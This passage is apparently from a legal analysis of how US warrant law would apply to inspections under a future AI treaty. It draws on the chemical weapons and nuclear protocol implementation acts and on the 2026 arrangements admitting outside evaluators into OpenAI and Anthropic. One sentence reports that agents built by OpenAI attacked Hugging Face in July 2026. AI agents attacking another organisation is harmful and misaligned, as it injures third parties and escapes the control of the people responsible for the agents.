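The government could subsidize an AI lab's new data center on the condition that it may inspect the building. A condition that also let it inspect the lab's offices in California would reach well beyond what the subsidy paid for. The same reasoning applies to federal land. In 2025, the Energy Department offered land at four of its sites for private AI data centers. A lease could reserve a right to inspect the buildings there, but a lease that opened everything else the company owned to inspection would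 be much harder to justify, especially if the inspectors were foreign and had no interest in the condition of the land.

### The waiver clause in the 1998 act

During the Senate debate on the Chemical Weapons Convention, opponents warned that companies could lose their rights through government contracts. In *Six Faulty Reasons for Supporting the Chemical Weapons Convention*, published by the conservative Heritage Foundation, Moore (1997) accepted that inspectors would need a warrant if an ordinary company refused entry, but claimed that government contractors "would not have the right to object". He cited no contract clause or statute for this, though *Zap* shows why the worry was plausible.

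Congress dealt with the problem in section 102 of the 1998 act, now section 6712 of Title 22 of the U.S. Code. Under that section, nobody may be required "to waive any right under the Constitution" for a purpose related to the act or the Convention, either as a condition of a federal contract or "as a condition for receiving any benefit from the United States". Section 308 added the same protection for contractors to the general law on federal procurement.

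The clause gives companies more certainty than the constitutional doctrine does. It forbids the government from requiring a waiver in return for a contract or benefit, so a judge does not have to decide whether the condition is related or proportional to the benefit. "Benefit" is broad enough that it would probably cover subsidies and many licenses, and a lease of federal land is both a contract and a benefit. Companies can still consent when inspectors arrive, since the clause forbids only requiring the waiver in advance.

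Section 308 makes an exception for ordinary contract supervision. An agency can still require a contractor to permit inspections that check whether it is performing the contract, so an audit like the one in *Zap* remains possible. The act also rules out advance consent through facility agreements, which the United States can sign with the international inspectorate to set out what inspectors may see at a particular plant. Such an agreement may not limit the owner's or operator's right to refuse an inspection.

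The clause covers only the chemical treaty, so it doesn't apply to AI, and Congress would have to decide whether to enact a similar one for AI. Such a clause would protect a lab that sells software to the Defense Department from losing its contract for refusing a treaty inspection. It would also prevent the government from using contracts as leverage over AI companies, as it may have been able to do with Hercules, which was probably willing to admit inspectors partly because it was a missile contractor.

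### The outside evaluators of 2026

In 2026, AI companies began to offer access without a treaty. After agents built by OpenAI attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

Anthropic's evaluators are supposed to have access comparable to an employee's, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (2026). They could observe training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. The first evaluator is the consulting firm Accenture, through its AI business Faculty. Anthropic acknowledged that the rules on access and reporting were not settled. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) describes negotiations over measures to protect trade secrets, such as having lab employees watch the evaluators.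 Anthropic also reserved the right to approve reports by firms it had not worked with before.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" too. In November, the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The access is narrower than an employee's. A safety researcher says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI answered that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

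Companies can set precise limits on their consent in individual agreements. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) provides for six people to work inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can withhold information from them because of technical obstacles, security risks or intellectual property, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

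Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) describes a six-week project due to begin in early December. Its staff may study a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can ask for more access, which OpenAI may refuse. Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models, but it can report which requests OpenAI turned down. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomed the agreements but objected that none of the four organizations involved will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. A treaty inspector would need to make a similar check, since his job is to verify what a company has declared.

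The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leaders of six AI companies signed on September 29, is broader and much less specific. The companies agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether their controls on their models are working (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). The accord does not create a common, government-appointed auditor or prescribe a single testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*, 2026). OpenAI has said that its November agreements support its commitments under the accord (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, 2026).

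These arrangements do not clearly exclude foreign evaluators. Accenture has its headquarters in Dublin, and Faculty and Apollo both began in London. Transluce's published terms contain no nationality rule, although OpenAI must approve each person and can screen for security and conflicts of interest. The accord's auditor clause, as quoted, does not mention nationality either. But admitting a private British firm is different from admitting an inspector who reports to the Chinese government, and none of these arrangements requires a lab to admit such an inspector. A lab's consent might not be enough anyway, because US export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export.

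The companies also appear free to stop the audits. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). A company that dropped its auditor would risk embarrassment, but the accord gives nobody a right to enter its offices. Transluce's published terms do not specify when OpenAI may end the pilot. If OpenAI ended it early, Transluce might have a breach-of-contract claim, but its staff could not insist on staying in the building.

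These evaluators are probably private parties, so contract and trespass law, not the Fourth Amendment, govern their access. The President's signature is some evidence of government encouragement, but the accord, as quoted, is much weaker encouragement than the railroad rules in *Skinner*. A lab that admits Apollo keeps its right to refuse a federal or treaty inspector, just as the hotel guest in *Stoner* kept his right to refuse a police search even though he expected a maid to enter his room.

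That could change if Congress required outside audits, which the accord suggests may eventually make sense. The lab's earlier invitation would not count as consent to the new inspections, and if the lab refused them, the government would need a warrant or an exception to the warrant requirement.

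## Routine and challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

If a chemical company refuses to admit treaty inspectors, the 1998 act that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention requires the government to get an administrative warrant for a routine inspection and a criminal warrant for a challenge inspection. The Clinton administration had proposed a less demanding rule. Critics of the treaty doubted that any rule could satisfy the Constitution and still let inspectors do their job.

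The Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Violations are hard to detect because many of the ingredients have peaceful uses. *Challenging Challenge Inspections* (Hersey and Ventura 1998) gives the example of thiodiglycol, which is used in felt-tip pens and is also a precursor of mustard gas. The treaty therefore lets inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an international body, visit private companies.

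The treaty lists dangerous chemicals in three schedules. Schedule 1 covers nerve agents and other chemicals with few uses except as weapons. Schedule 2 covers toxic chemicals that industry makes only in modest quantities, and Schedule 3 covers those it makes in bulk. A declared plant is open to routine inspection if, for example, it makes more than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals or 200 metric tons of Schedule 3 chemicals a year. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists these thresholds in its regulations, *Initial and Routine Inspections of Declared Facilities*, which also cover plants that make more than 200 tons of many ordinary organic chemicals.

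### The Justice Department's proposal

On September 10, 1996, Richard Shiffrin of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, explained the administration's plan to a Senate subcommittee. In his testimony, *Fourth Amendment Issues Raised by Chemical Weapons* (1996), he assumed that most companies would consent to inspections because the chemical industry supported the treaty.

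If a declared plant refused a routine inspection, the government would seek an administrative warrant. Shiffrin argued, following *Camara* and *Barlow's*, that a judge would have sufficient grounds to issue one. The OPCW would select plants by neutral criteria, inspectors would check only whether the plant's declaration was accurate and its activities complied with the treaty, and most plants would receive at most two routine inspections a year. He added that federal laws on hazardous waste, toxic substances, air and water already regulated the industry pervasively. He could have used this to argue under *Burger* for inspections without a warrant, but he used it only to support issuing one.

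The Department proposed the same treatment for a challenge inspection of a declared plant. The owner of an undeclared site, however, probably did not belong to the regulated chemical industry and had no reason to expect inspectors. Shiffrin said the government might therefore need a criminal warrant to inspect such a site, based on probable cause to believe that someone was violating the treaty or the act.

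His position on declared plants was defensible, because *Barlow's* allows an administrative warrant on specific evidence that falls short of criminal probable cause. But a challenge inspection begins with an accusation, and the treaty requires its members to criminalize the activities it prohibits. If officials wanted to use the inspection to gather evidence for a prosecution, *Michigan v. Tyler* would require a criminal warrant, even at a declared plant.

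### The critics and the supporters

Roger Pilon of the Cato Institute told a Senate subcommittee that the treaty was both unconstitutional and useless. He agreed with Yoo's Appointments Clause objection and shared Yoo's doubts that the inspections would pass the test in *Burger*. He also attacked that test, calling the exception for closely regulated industries "pernicious to the core". In his reading, the Fourth Amendment forbids any search that particular facts do not justify, and a disinterested person must judge those facts. He did not accept a regular schedule or an objective selection plan as a substitute.

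That reading would rule out the area inspections in *Camara* and the junkyard inspection in *Burger*, so a court could adopt it only by abandoning decades of precedent. Pilon's practical objection was stronger. If the United States required warrants, other countries could set up similar obstacles, and American inspectors would learn less abroad. He concluded that the treaty could not both respect the Constitution and serve its purpose.

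The treaty's supporters included the law professor Barry Kellman and his co-author Edward Tanzman. In a 1994 paper that Pilon quotes, Kellman argued that courts would tolerate more intrusive inspections because their main aim was to verify that nobody was making chemical weapons, and punishing violators was secondary. Tanzman wanted Congress to forbid injunctions against inspections and let companies claim damages afterwards, because an injunction could put the United States in breach of the treaty.

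Kellman's argument resembles the reasoning in *Frank*, which the Supreme Court rejected in *Camara*. On damages, Pilon asked whether the government could also restrict someone's speech as long as it paid compensation. The law professor Ronald Rotunda made the same point more precisely in *The Chemical Weapons Convention*. The Fifth Amendment allows the government to take property if it pays, but the Fourth Amendment has no such provision for unreasonable searches.

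In a 1998 article, Rotunda emphasized that the treaty lets inspectors choose what to examine, read documents, take photographs and collect samples, and that nothing in it requires an oath or a judge. He compared this to the general warrants that British officials had used against colonial merchants. The comparison fits the treaty's text better than it fits the American plan for carrying it out, since one of the bills then before Congress provided for search warrants, as Rotunda acknowledged in a footnote.

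Rotunda also relied on *Chandler v. Miller* (1997), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Georgia law that required candidates for state office to pass a drug test. The Court reasoned in part that the law would catch few drug users, because candidates could choose the test date and abstain beforehand. Rotunda argued that the chemical inspections were similarly easy to evade. Inspectors could check trucks leaving a site but not personal cars, although a car's trunk could hold enough poison to kill many people. The argument is weaker if a judge has approved the inspection, since Georgia tested candidates without warrants or suspicion. But it still gives an owner a reason to ask whether an intrusive inspection is likely to find anything.

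Hersey and Ventura examined a bill introduced in the Senate in April 1997. Under it, an official had to issue a warrant for either kind of inspection if the government swore that:

- the treaty was in force
- the site was subject to the type of inspection requested
- the government had followed the required procedures
- the inspection would be reasonable and stay within its permitted scope

To get a warrant, the government did not have to show evidence that the company had done anything wrong, a standard close to the one *Camara* sets for routine inspections. But a state can request a challenge inspection of any location in another member's territory, including a private home, so being "subject to" one does not distinguish a particular site from any other. Hersey and Ventura therefore thought that using such warrants for challenge inspections would violate the Fourth Amendment. They also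 objected to a clause in the bill that barred courts from issuing injunctions to stop an inspection.

They did not think a stricter standard would save the treaty. The OPCW would probably pass on an accusation without the evidence behind it, so the government could seldom show probable cause.

### The Senate requires a criminal warrant

The Senate approved the Convention by 74 votes to 26 on April 24, 1997, five days before it took effect. The Senate attached 28 conditions that were binding on the President (U.S. Senate, 1997). The last dealt with searches and required the President to certify, before the United States could formally join, that the government would obtain a warrant for certain inspections without consent. Challenge inspections would require a criminal warrant, and routine inspections of declared facilities would require an administrative warrant. President Clinton made that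 certification on April 25 in his *Message to the Congress on the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997). Congress wrote the same rule into the 1998 act.

| Inspection without consent | Justice Department, 1996 | 1998 act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Routine, declared plant | Administrative warrant | Administrative warrant |
| Challenge, declared plant | Administrative warrant | Criminal warrant |
| Challenge, undeclared site | Possibly a criminal warrant | Criminal warrant |

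The change for declared plants has the odd result that an accusation makes it harder for inspectors to get in. If a foreign government accused a declared plant in Texas of making nerve agent, the United States would need probable cause to compel the plant to accept a challenge inspection. It would need no evidence against the plant if the OPCW selected it for a routine inspection a month later.

There is still a good reason for the distinction, because a neutral selection plan treats similar plants alike, whereas a challenge singles out one company, possibly a rival of companies in the requesting state. A challenge inspection could also lead to a prosecution. But Congress may protect owners more than the Fourth Amendment requires, so the 1998 act does not prove that the Constitution requires a criminal warrant at a declared site. For AI inspections, Congress could return to the Department's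 1996 position and let the courts decide whether it was right.

### From notice to entry

Sections 6724 to 6727 of Title 22 of the U.S. Code set out the inspection procedure, which begins with written notice to the site's owner and operator. For a routine inspection, the US National Authority must send the notice within six hours of hearing from the OPCW, or as soon as possible after that. For a challenge inspection, it can send the notice at any time it considers appropriate. The notice must give the inspectors' names, the inspection dates and the reason the OPCW selected the site. For a challenge inspection, it must also include "all appropriate evidence or reasons" from the country alleging a violation.

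The government must then ask for consent, which the company can refuse "for any reason or no reason". BIS gives the company four hours to answer. If the company refuses or does not reply, the government can apply ex parte for a warrant.

To get a warrant for a routine inspection, the government submits an affidavit. It must show that the Convention is in force and that the site has to report data under the act and is subject to routine inspection. It must also state the purpose of the visit, the earliest and latest times, and the areas, documents and items that inspectors want to examine. It must show, too, that the OPCW selected the site under the treaty's procedures. For Schedule 3 plants, the OPCW selects sites at random, weighted by geography and by what it knows about them. If the affidavit covers all this, the judge "shall promptly issue" the warrant.

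The random draw is enough to justify selecting a Schedule 3 plant. The OPCW uses more judgment in choosing Schedule 2 plants, since it considers the chemical's risk and the site's characteristics. The act therefore requires the government to give the judge all appropriate information it has received about the selection.

The affidavit must also show that the inspection stays within two numerical limits. First, a Schedule 2 plant, a Schedule 3 plant or a plant that makes ordinary organic chemicals must not already have had more than one routine inspection that calendar year, so a judge can authorize a second inspection but not a third. Second, the inspection must not bring the combined national total for Schedule 3 and organic chemical plants above 20 for the year. Challenge inspections and inspections of Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 plants don't count toward that total. Los Angeles lost in *Patel*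 partly because its ordinance set no limit on how often the police could inspect a hotel, so a similar cap would also help the government defend an AI statute.

### What inspectors may not see

An inspection may not extend to data on finances, pricing, personnel, patents or research unless the Convention requires it. The act also protects sales and marketing data, other than shipping records, and data that a company keeps to comply with environmental or workplace safety rules. Inspectors may ask for samples, but no sample may go to a laboratory outside the United States.

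The exclusion of research data would matter greatly to an AI lab, whose training code and experimental results are research data. But the words "unless required by the Convention" make this protection depend on what the treaty requires. The November 2025 draft AI agreement provides for continuous verification of how companies use their chips, and inspectors might say they cannot verify this without reading some code. To protect the code, Congress would have to define what inspectors may read instead of copying the chemical act's list.

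Congress also tried to separate treaty inspections from ordinary regulation. The act bars employees of the Environmental Protection Agency and OSHA from accompanying the inspectors, which reassures companies that the visit won't turn into a search for pollution or safety violations. But an FBI agent must usually accompany the inspectors, so the inspections aren't completely separate from law enforcement.

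### Criminal warrants and presidential refusals

If a company refuses a challenge inspection, the government must get a warrant by showing a judge probable cause to believe that someone has violated or is violating the act. It must also give the judge any appropriate evidence from the accusing state. The warrant has to specify which areas, documents, data, equipment and computers inspectors may examine, what samples they may take and who the inspectors are.

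Section 6726 of the U.S. Code makes it unlawful to willfully refuse an inspection "authorized by this chapter". A company can still withhold consent for any reason, probably because the act authorizes an inspection only once the government has consent or a warrant. On that reading, a company can turn inspectors away without penalty on their first visit, but not after a judge has issued a warrant. Camara, by contrast, was criminally charged for refusing to allow a warrantless inspection.

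Under section 6727, the President may refuse a request to inspect any facility if he determines that the inspection may threaten national security. This power covers both routine and challenge inspections and doesn't require a court's approval. But the Convention might not permit such a refusal. In a challenge inspection, it allows a state to protect sensitive equipment through managed access, which is much narrower than keeping inspectors out. A President who relied on section 6727 could therefore act lawfully under American law and still put the United States in breach of the treaty.

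The same power in an AI statute would appeal to the Defense Department, which could shield a data center that runs classified work. It would appeal less to China, which would have to accept that the President could close any American site to inspectors on his own judgment.

### Paragraph 41 and American compliance

A judge may refuse to issue a criminal warrant because the evidence is too weak. Such a refusal is less likely to put the United States in breach of the treaty because of paragraph 41 of the rules for challenge inspections (Verification Annex, Part X). The paragraph requires the inspected state to give inspectors as much access as it can, but lets the state take into account its "constitutional obligations" on property rights and on searches and seizures. The Justice Department told the Senate that if the Fourth Amendment prevented a challenge inspection, the United States would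 remain in full compliance with the treaty.

That is probably right about the denial of entry, but paragraph 42 requires a state that gives less than full access to make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion by other means. The United States would have to do this even if a judge's order kept the inspectors out. Paragraph 41 also forbids a state to use the clause to hide a violation.

Rotunda considered this protection too narrow. Only a government can invoke paragraph 41, so it does not protect an owner if the United States decides to let inspectors in. Inspectors also cannot tell whether a state is hiding a violation unless they see the site. He also objected that the paragraph covers only certain access during challenge inspections, which implies that constitutional limits do not excuse denying access in other cases. If an American court refused an administrative warrant for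 a routine inspection, the United States would therefore have a weaker defense for denying access. The Justice Department did not address such a refusal because it expected judges to grant those warrants.

Hersey and Ventura argued that using paragraph 41 would be too damaging for the United States, even if it was legally entitled to, because other countries would assume it was hiding weapons. They expected Americans to assume the same of Iran if it turned away inspectors to protect a factory owner's rights. Koplow had made a similar point in 1988. Hersey and Ventura also doubted that a government could clear up the suspicion by other means, because it could offer only its word.

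They were right about the political damage but exaggerated the lack of alternatives. The treaty allows inspectors to collect data at the perimeter and exits before they enter a site, and the owner might volunteer records or let them into some rooms. A warrant requirement would look less like an excuse if the judge were independent and the same law applied in every case. The same explanation would be less convincing from a country whose courts always do what its government wants.

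The treaty's timetable also gives an American court time to act. The OPCW must notify the United States at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive in the country, and the United States has up to 108 hours after they arrive to let them inside the site. Officials therefore have at least 120 hours, or five days, to seek consent and then a warrant, compared with the 24 hours they would have under the draft AI agreement.

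### What has happened in practice

The Commerce Department hosted the first inspection of an American chemical company under the treaty in May 2000. By then, according to BIS, the OPCW had already carried out more than 300 industrial inspections in other countries. BIS counted 67 American inspections by February 2006 and 100 by November 2008, an average of about 12 a year. When it announced the hundredth, BIS (2008) said that no company had reported a loss of confidential business information. The inspections continue, and BIS has been advising companies on how a change in their status affects their chance of being inspected in early 2027.

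A routine inspection consists mostly of explaining the plant and checking its records. BIS's *Lessons learned from industry inspections* recommends starting with a thorough briefing, which the agency's rules limit to three hours, followed by a tour of the site by car. Staff should plan the route to avoid sensitive areas. Inspectors look for signs of weapons production, such as unusual protective equipment or a clinic prepared to treat nerve gas exposure. At Schedule 2 plants, they also check whether opening inventory plus production equals shipments plus closing inventory. Records stay at the plant unless the company agrees otherwise.

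Similar accounting could work for chips, which are easier to track than liquids because they have serial numbers. Inspectors could check that the opening inventory plus deliveries equals removals plus the chips still in the racks. The chemical inspections suggest that American companies can tolerate foreign inspectors who count things under escort. They are weaker evidence that companies could tolerate inspectors who want to read software, since a chemical company can often prove what it made without revealing how.

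BIS's announcement of the hundredth inspection and its guide to lessons learned do not mention refusals or warrants, so they do not show how many companies have refused consent or whether the government has ever sought a warrant. Companies have reason to consent because most have nothing to hide, the government can probably get an administrative warrant if they refuse, and escorts can settle disputes on the spot.

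No country appears to have requested a challenge inspection during the Convention's first 25 years. Governments may have feared the diplomatic consequences of making a public accusation, or of being wrong. American courts have therefore had no chance to test the criminal warrant rule, and nobody knows how other countries would react if the United States relied on paragraph 41.

### An undeclared warehouse full of chips

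Suppose an AI treaty is in force and Congress has copied the chemical act's rules. China tells the treaty body that an American company is hiding 5,000 H100 chips in an Ohio warehouse. China's evidence is an intercepted message and a report from a spy in a shipping company, and it will not reveal either. The warehouse is not a declared site. When officials ask to inspect it, the owner refuses.

The government now needs a criminal warrant, which requires probable cause that the owner is committing a crime. Owning chips is legal, so Congress would first have to make it an offense to keep a large cluster outside the declared sites.

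China's accusation alone would not establish probable cause. In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), police received an anonymous letter claiming that a wife would drive to Florida and her husband would fly there to drive the car back loaded with drugs. Officers confirmed that the husband had flown to Florida and was driving north, and the Supreme Court held that the letter and their observations together established probable cause. The Court also said that a judge can't rely on an officer's bare statement that a reliable source reported a crime. A certificate that China has "credible information" would be the same kind of statement, with a foreign government as the source.

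China could give officials a lead they can check without learning how China obtained it, such as the address, a container number and a delivery date. Federal agents might then find import records for the chips, and they could look for signs of heavy electricity use. The chips alone would draw 3.5 megawatts, or perhaps 7 with cooling and other equipment. A cold-storage warehouse or a bitcoin mine can also use a lot of power, so electricity records alone would prove little. But if a company had imported 5,000 chips, registered none of them and installed large cooling units at the address China named, a judge would probably issue the warrant. In the affidavit, the agents would swear to what they had found and would not mention China's spy.

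If agents could not confirm the lead, the government would need the evidence behind it from China. The judge could examine that evidence ex parte, but China would first have to give it to American officials, the people China most wants to keep it from. The United States also limits the intelligence it shares. In another condition, the U.S. Senate generally barred the government from giving the OPCW any intelligence unless officials had removed everything that could reveal sources and methods. The intelligence agencies also had to approve each release. An American challenge to a Chinese warehouse would therefore probably rest on a similarly edited summary.

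Secrecy could also cause trouble after the inspection. If agents found the chips and prosecutors charged the owner, the defense could ask to see the evidence behind the warrant. A court might let the government withhold some of it, but prosecutors might have to drop the case to protect the rest. Congress could avoid this by treating the warehouse search purely as verification and barring prosecutors from using the results. It might then allow an administrative warrant based on specific evidence, as Stockton and his co-authors recommended for undeclared chemical sites. That warrant would be easier to get, but the bar on using the results would let a company caught with hidden chips escape punishment unless prosecutors had independent evidence.

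The chemical treaty's 120 hours would also be long enough to finish an illegal training run. By the draft agreement's estimates, 5,000 chips could perform the prohibited 10²⁴ operations in about 56 hours. The chemical act also requires officials to notify the company before they apply for a warrant, which would give the owner a chance to move the chips. Agents could watch the doors in the meantime, but if Congress copied the exclusion for personal cars, employees could drive chips out past the inspectors. An AI statute should let officials seek the warrant before they notify the owner, unless the circumstances justify an emergency entry without a warrant.

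If the judge refuses the warrant, the consequences depend on the treaty. Under a treaty with a clause like paragraph 41, the United States could explain that its Constitution prevented the search and offer other evidence, such as power readings or an inspection of the owner's declared sites. China might still suspect a cover-up, but it could not fairly call the denial of entry a breach. The November 2025 draft has no such clause, so the United States could then comply lawfully only if the owner consented.

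## How the IAEA Additional Protocol Implementation Act handles entry

The United States Additional Protocol Implementation Act of 2006 (22 U.S.C. chapter 88) covers nuclear inspections. It lets officials use an administrative warrant even when suspicion prompts the inspection, whereas the chemical weapons act requires a criminal warrant once another country accuses an American company. The 2006 act also lets officials enter some sites on two hours' notice without a warrant or the owner's consent, if the Fourth Amendment permits it.

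### Why a nuclear power accepted inspections

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards, the inspections and accounting checks that show whether a country is diverting nuclear material to weapons. The United States has no such duty because the treaty recognizes it as a nuclear weapon state. But in 1967, President Johnson had offered to open American civilian nuclear plants to the IAEA to show other countries that inspections would not put their industries at a commercial disadvantage. In *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, Secretary of State Colin Powell (2002) called the offer critical to winning over countries such as Germany and Japan.

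After the 1991 Gulf War, the world learned that Iraq had secretly pursued nuclear weapons, partly near sites the IAEA was already inspecting. In 1997, the agency's board approved a model Additional Protocol. Countries that adopt it declare more of their nuclear activities and grant *complementary access*, which lets inspectors visit places that ordinary safeguards inspections don't cover. The US version took effect on January 6, 2009, according to *Status of Implementation of IAEA Safeguards in the United States* (Goodman and Adams, 2019).

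The US Additional Protocol differs from the IAEA's model mainly in its national security exclusion, which lets the United States withhold any activity, location or information of "direct national security significance". Ambassador Linton Brooks, who then ran the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, testified that the government could invoke the exclusion "unilaterally and without explanation", according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2004). If officials admit inspectors to a sensitive place, they can use managed access, such as covering equipment, removing papers, logging off computers or, in exceptional cases, letting only individual inspectors into part of the site.

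The exclusion does little harm to the nuclear regime because everyone knows that the United States makes nuclear weapons at undeclared sites, and the IAEA does not try to prove that the American declaration is complete. Under an AI treaty that capped training in both the United States and China, each country would want that proof from the other, and a similar exclusion would let either hide its largest training runs.

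### Notice, escorts and scope

Sections 8121 and 8122 of the U.S. Code cover the steps before entry. Inspectors may not visit any location in the United States without the US government's authorization. At private sites, employees of the Environmental Protection Agency and the two federal workplace safety agencies may not take part, and the government must keep the number of American escorts to a minimum. But a later section requires American officials to accompany the inspectors at all times, so it would be hard to argue that the United States plays no part in the search.

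The government must send written notice to the owner, operator, occupant or agent in charge as soon as possible after the IAEA asks for access. The notice states:

- the purpose of the visit
- the basis for selecting the location
- what the inspectors will do
- when the visit will start and how long it should last
- the inspectors' names and titles

Each visit requires a new notice, and the inspectors and their escorts must show credentials before they enter. An owner who receives this notice knows much more than Roland Camara did when deciding whether to let inspectors in.

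Inspectors may do whatever Article 6 of the Protocol permits at the type of location they are inspecting. As under the chemical weapons act, they may not examine research data or several kinds of business records unless the Protocol requires it.

### The right to refuse and the offense of refusing

Section 8123 of the U.S. Code allows an owner to withhold consent "for any reason or no reason". Section 8124 makes it unlawful to willfully refuse a complementary access "authorized by this subchapter". Section 8142 sets a civil penalty of up to $25,000 for each violation, and each day a refusal continues is a separate violation.

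These provisions are consistent if access becomes "authorized" only once officials have consent, a warrant or some other lawful basis for entering. The text supports this reading, because section 8121 authorizes access "in accordance with this chapter", and the chapter includes the rules on consent and warrants. Under this reading, an owner can refuse entry without penalty when officials have no such basis, but must admit inspectors once a judge issues a warrant.

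A court would almost certainly disagree if the government argued instead that access becomes authorized as soon as American officials approve the IAEA's request. Under that reading, an owner would risk a penalty of $25,000 a day for using a right that the preceding section grants. The law would also punish people for refusing a warrantless search, as San Francisco tried to do in *Camara*.

The reconciliation works less well for entry on two hours' notice. No judge has approved it in advance, so an owner who refuses has to guess whether the Fourth Amendment allows the entry. The owner can request a hearing before an administrative judge within 15 days of receiving notice of the penalty, but that hearing comes after the refusal, so the owner would lack the precompliance review that the Court required in *Patel*. An owner might escape the penalty by arguing that an honest mistake about the Constitution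 is not a willful refusal, though courts do not always read "willfully" that narrowly.

### Two grounds for the same kind of warrant

If the owner refuses, the government can apply ex parte to a federal district or magistrate judge for an administrative warrant. An official must submit an affidavit with eight parts:

1. The Protocol is in force.
2. The location is subject to complementary access.
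3. The purpose of the visit is consistent with Article 4 of the Protocol.
4. The request itself complies with Article 4.
5. The inspectors will stay within the limits of Article 6, including in what they collect.
6. A list identifies the items, documents and areas they will search or seize.
7. A schedule gives the earliest start, the expected length and the times of day.
8. The location was selected on one of two permitted grounds.

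The warrant must specify the same matters and also identify the inspectors and their American escorts.

The two grounds in the eighth part closely follow *Barlow's*. One is a reasonable general plan based on specific neutral criteria. The other is probable cause, "on the basis of specific evidence", to believe that information someone had to report about a location is wrong or incomplete and that the location contains evidence of this. The table compares the warrants the two acts require when an owner refuses entry.

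| Reason for the visit | Chemical weapons act | Nuclear act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral selection plan | Administrative warrant | Administrative warrant |
| Suspicion about a declared site | Criminal warrant for a challenge inspection | Administrative warrant |
| Suspicion about an undeclared site | Criminal warrant | Administrative warrant, if a reporting duty applied |

The difference makes some sense because a chemical challenge inspection starts with an accusation, whereas the IAEA usually starts with a question about a declaration, such as why two figures do not match. The IAEA normally has to let the United States explain before it asks to visit, and the cause may be a clerical error. Officials who wanted evidence to prosecute someone for hiding nuclear material would still need a criminal warrant under *Michigan v. Tyler*.

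In practice, the administrative warrant may not be much easier to get than a criminal one. On the suspicion ground, officials need evidence both of a violation and of what they will find at the location, much as they would for a criminal warrant. A judge might accept somewhat weaker evidence because *Barlow's* does not require criminal probable cause. The clearer advantage is that officials need to show only a reporting failure, which can be innocent.

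Some visits that the Protocol allows would satisfy neither ground for a warrant. Article 4 bars the IAEA from verifying declarations "mechanistically or systematically", so inspectors may choose a location by judgment. Suppose exports from a factory that makes centrifuge parts rise sharply, and inspectors want to visit it for that reason. The rise is not probable cause to believe that the factory's report is wrong, and no neutral plan selected the factory, so a judge should refuse the warrant.

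The consequences of a refusal depend on the type of location. For a factory, the Protocol lets the United States satisfy the IAEA by other means if it cannot provide access. Powell's analysis mentions no such alternative for a uranium mine or a declared nuclear site, so a refusal there could put the United States in breach. The IAEA could reduce the risk by choosing some locations at random from a fixed list. Random selection would probably count as a neutral plan without amounting to systematic verification of every declaration.

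### Whether the judge has enough to decide

Read literally, section 8123 leaves the judge very little to decide. The judge "shall promptly issue" the warrant upon an affidavit "stating" the required facts, including that probable cause exists. An official could apparently get a warrant by writing that there is specific evidence, without describing any.

The Fourth Amendment does not allow a warrant to rest on an official's sworn belief without supporting facts. In *Nathanson v. United States* (1933), a customs agent swore that he had cause to suspect, and did believe, that smuggled liquor was in a house. The Supreme Court held the warrant invalid because the agent had given no facts to support his belief. The Fifth Circuit reached a similar result for an inspection plan in *Gretna*.

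The Act's mandatory wording is a problem because a judge's duty to issue a warrant seems to depend on whether an official has asserted probable cause. The federal rules for criminal warrants are also mandatory, but they make the duty depend on whether probable cause exists, providing that a judge "must issue the warrant if there is probable cause".

Another sentence in section 8123 largely answers the objection by requiring the government to give the judge "all appropriate information" about the basis for selection. This requirement would serve no purpose if the judge could not evaluate the information. Courts also prefer to read a statute in a way that keeps it constitutional. A judge would therefore probably take "stating" to mean stating with supporting facts, at least for the selection. A bare statement is harmless for the first few parts of the affidavit, because facts such as the Protocol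 being in force can be established without evidence from a secret source.

The word "appropriate" could still cause disputes. The government might say that the IAEA's reasons are too sensitive to share, or that the IAEA never gave them. The judge could then refuse the warrant, though the act does not state this. Congress could prevent this dispute in an AI statute by requiring the judge to find, before issuing a warrant, that the facts in the affidavit support one of the two grounds.

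### Entry on two hours' notice

The IAEA must normally give the United States at least 24 hours' notice. Under Article 4.b(ii), however, inspectors who are already at a nuclear site for another inspection or a design check can ask to see any other place on that site with at least two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. The short notice makes it harder to move material between buildings while inspectors are elsewhere on the site.

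For these visits, section 8123 lets the government enter without a warrant or consent "to the extent such access is consistent with the Fourth Amendment". The U.S. Senate's *U.S. Additional Protocol Implementation Act* (2006), a committee bill from April of that year, already excepted expedited access from the consent rule. The enacted clause gives officials statutory authority to enter, but it does not create an exception to the warrant requirement or specify which existing exception they should rely on. Three existing exceptions could plausibly apply.

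Justice White wrote in *Camara* that officials could inspect without a warrant in an emergency, and he cited older cases on spoiled food and smallpox. Officials could enter at once if radiation were leaking or if an inspector saw workers loading undeclared nuclear material onto a truck.

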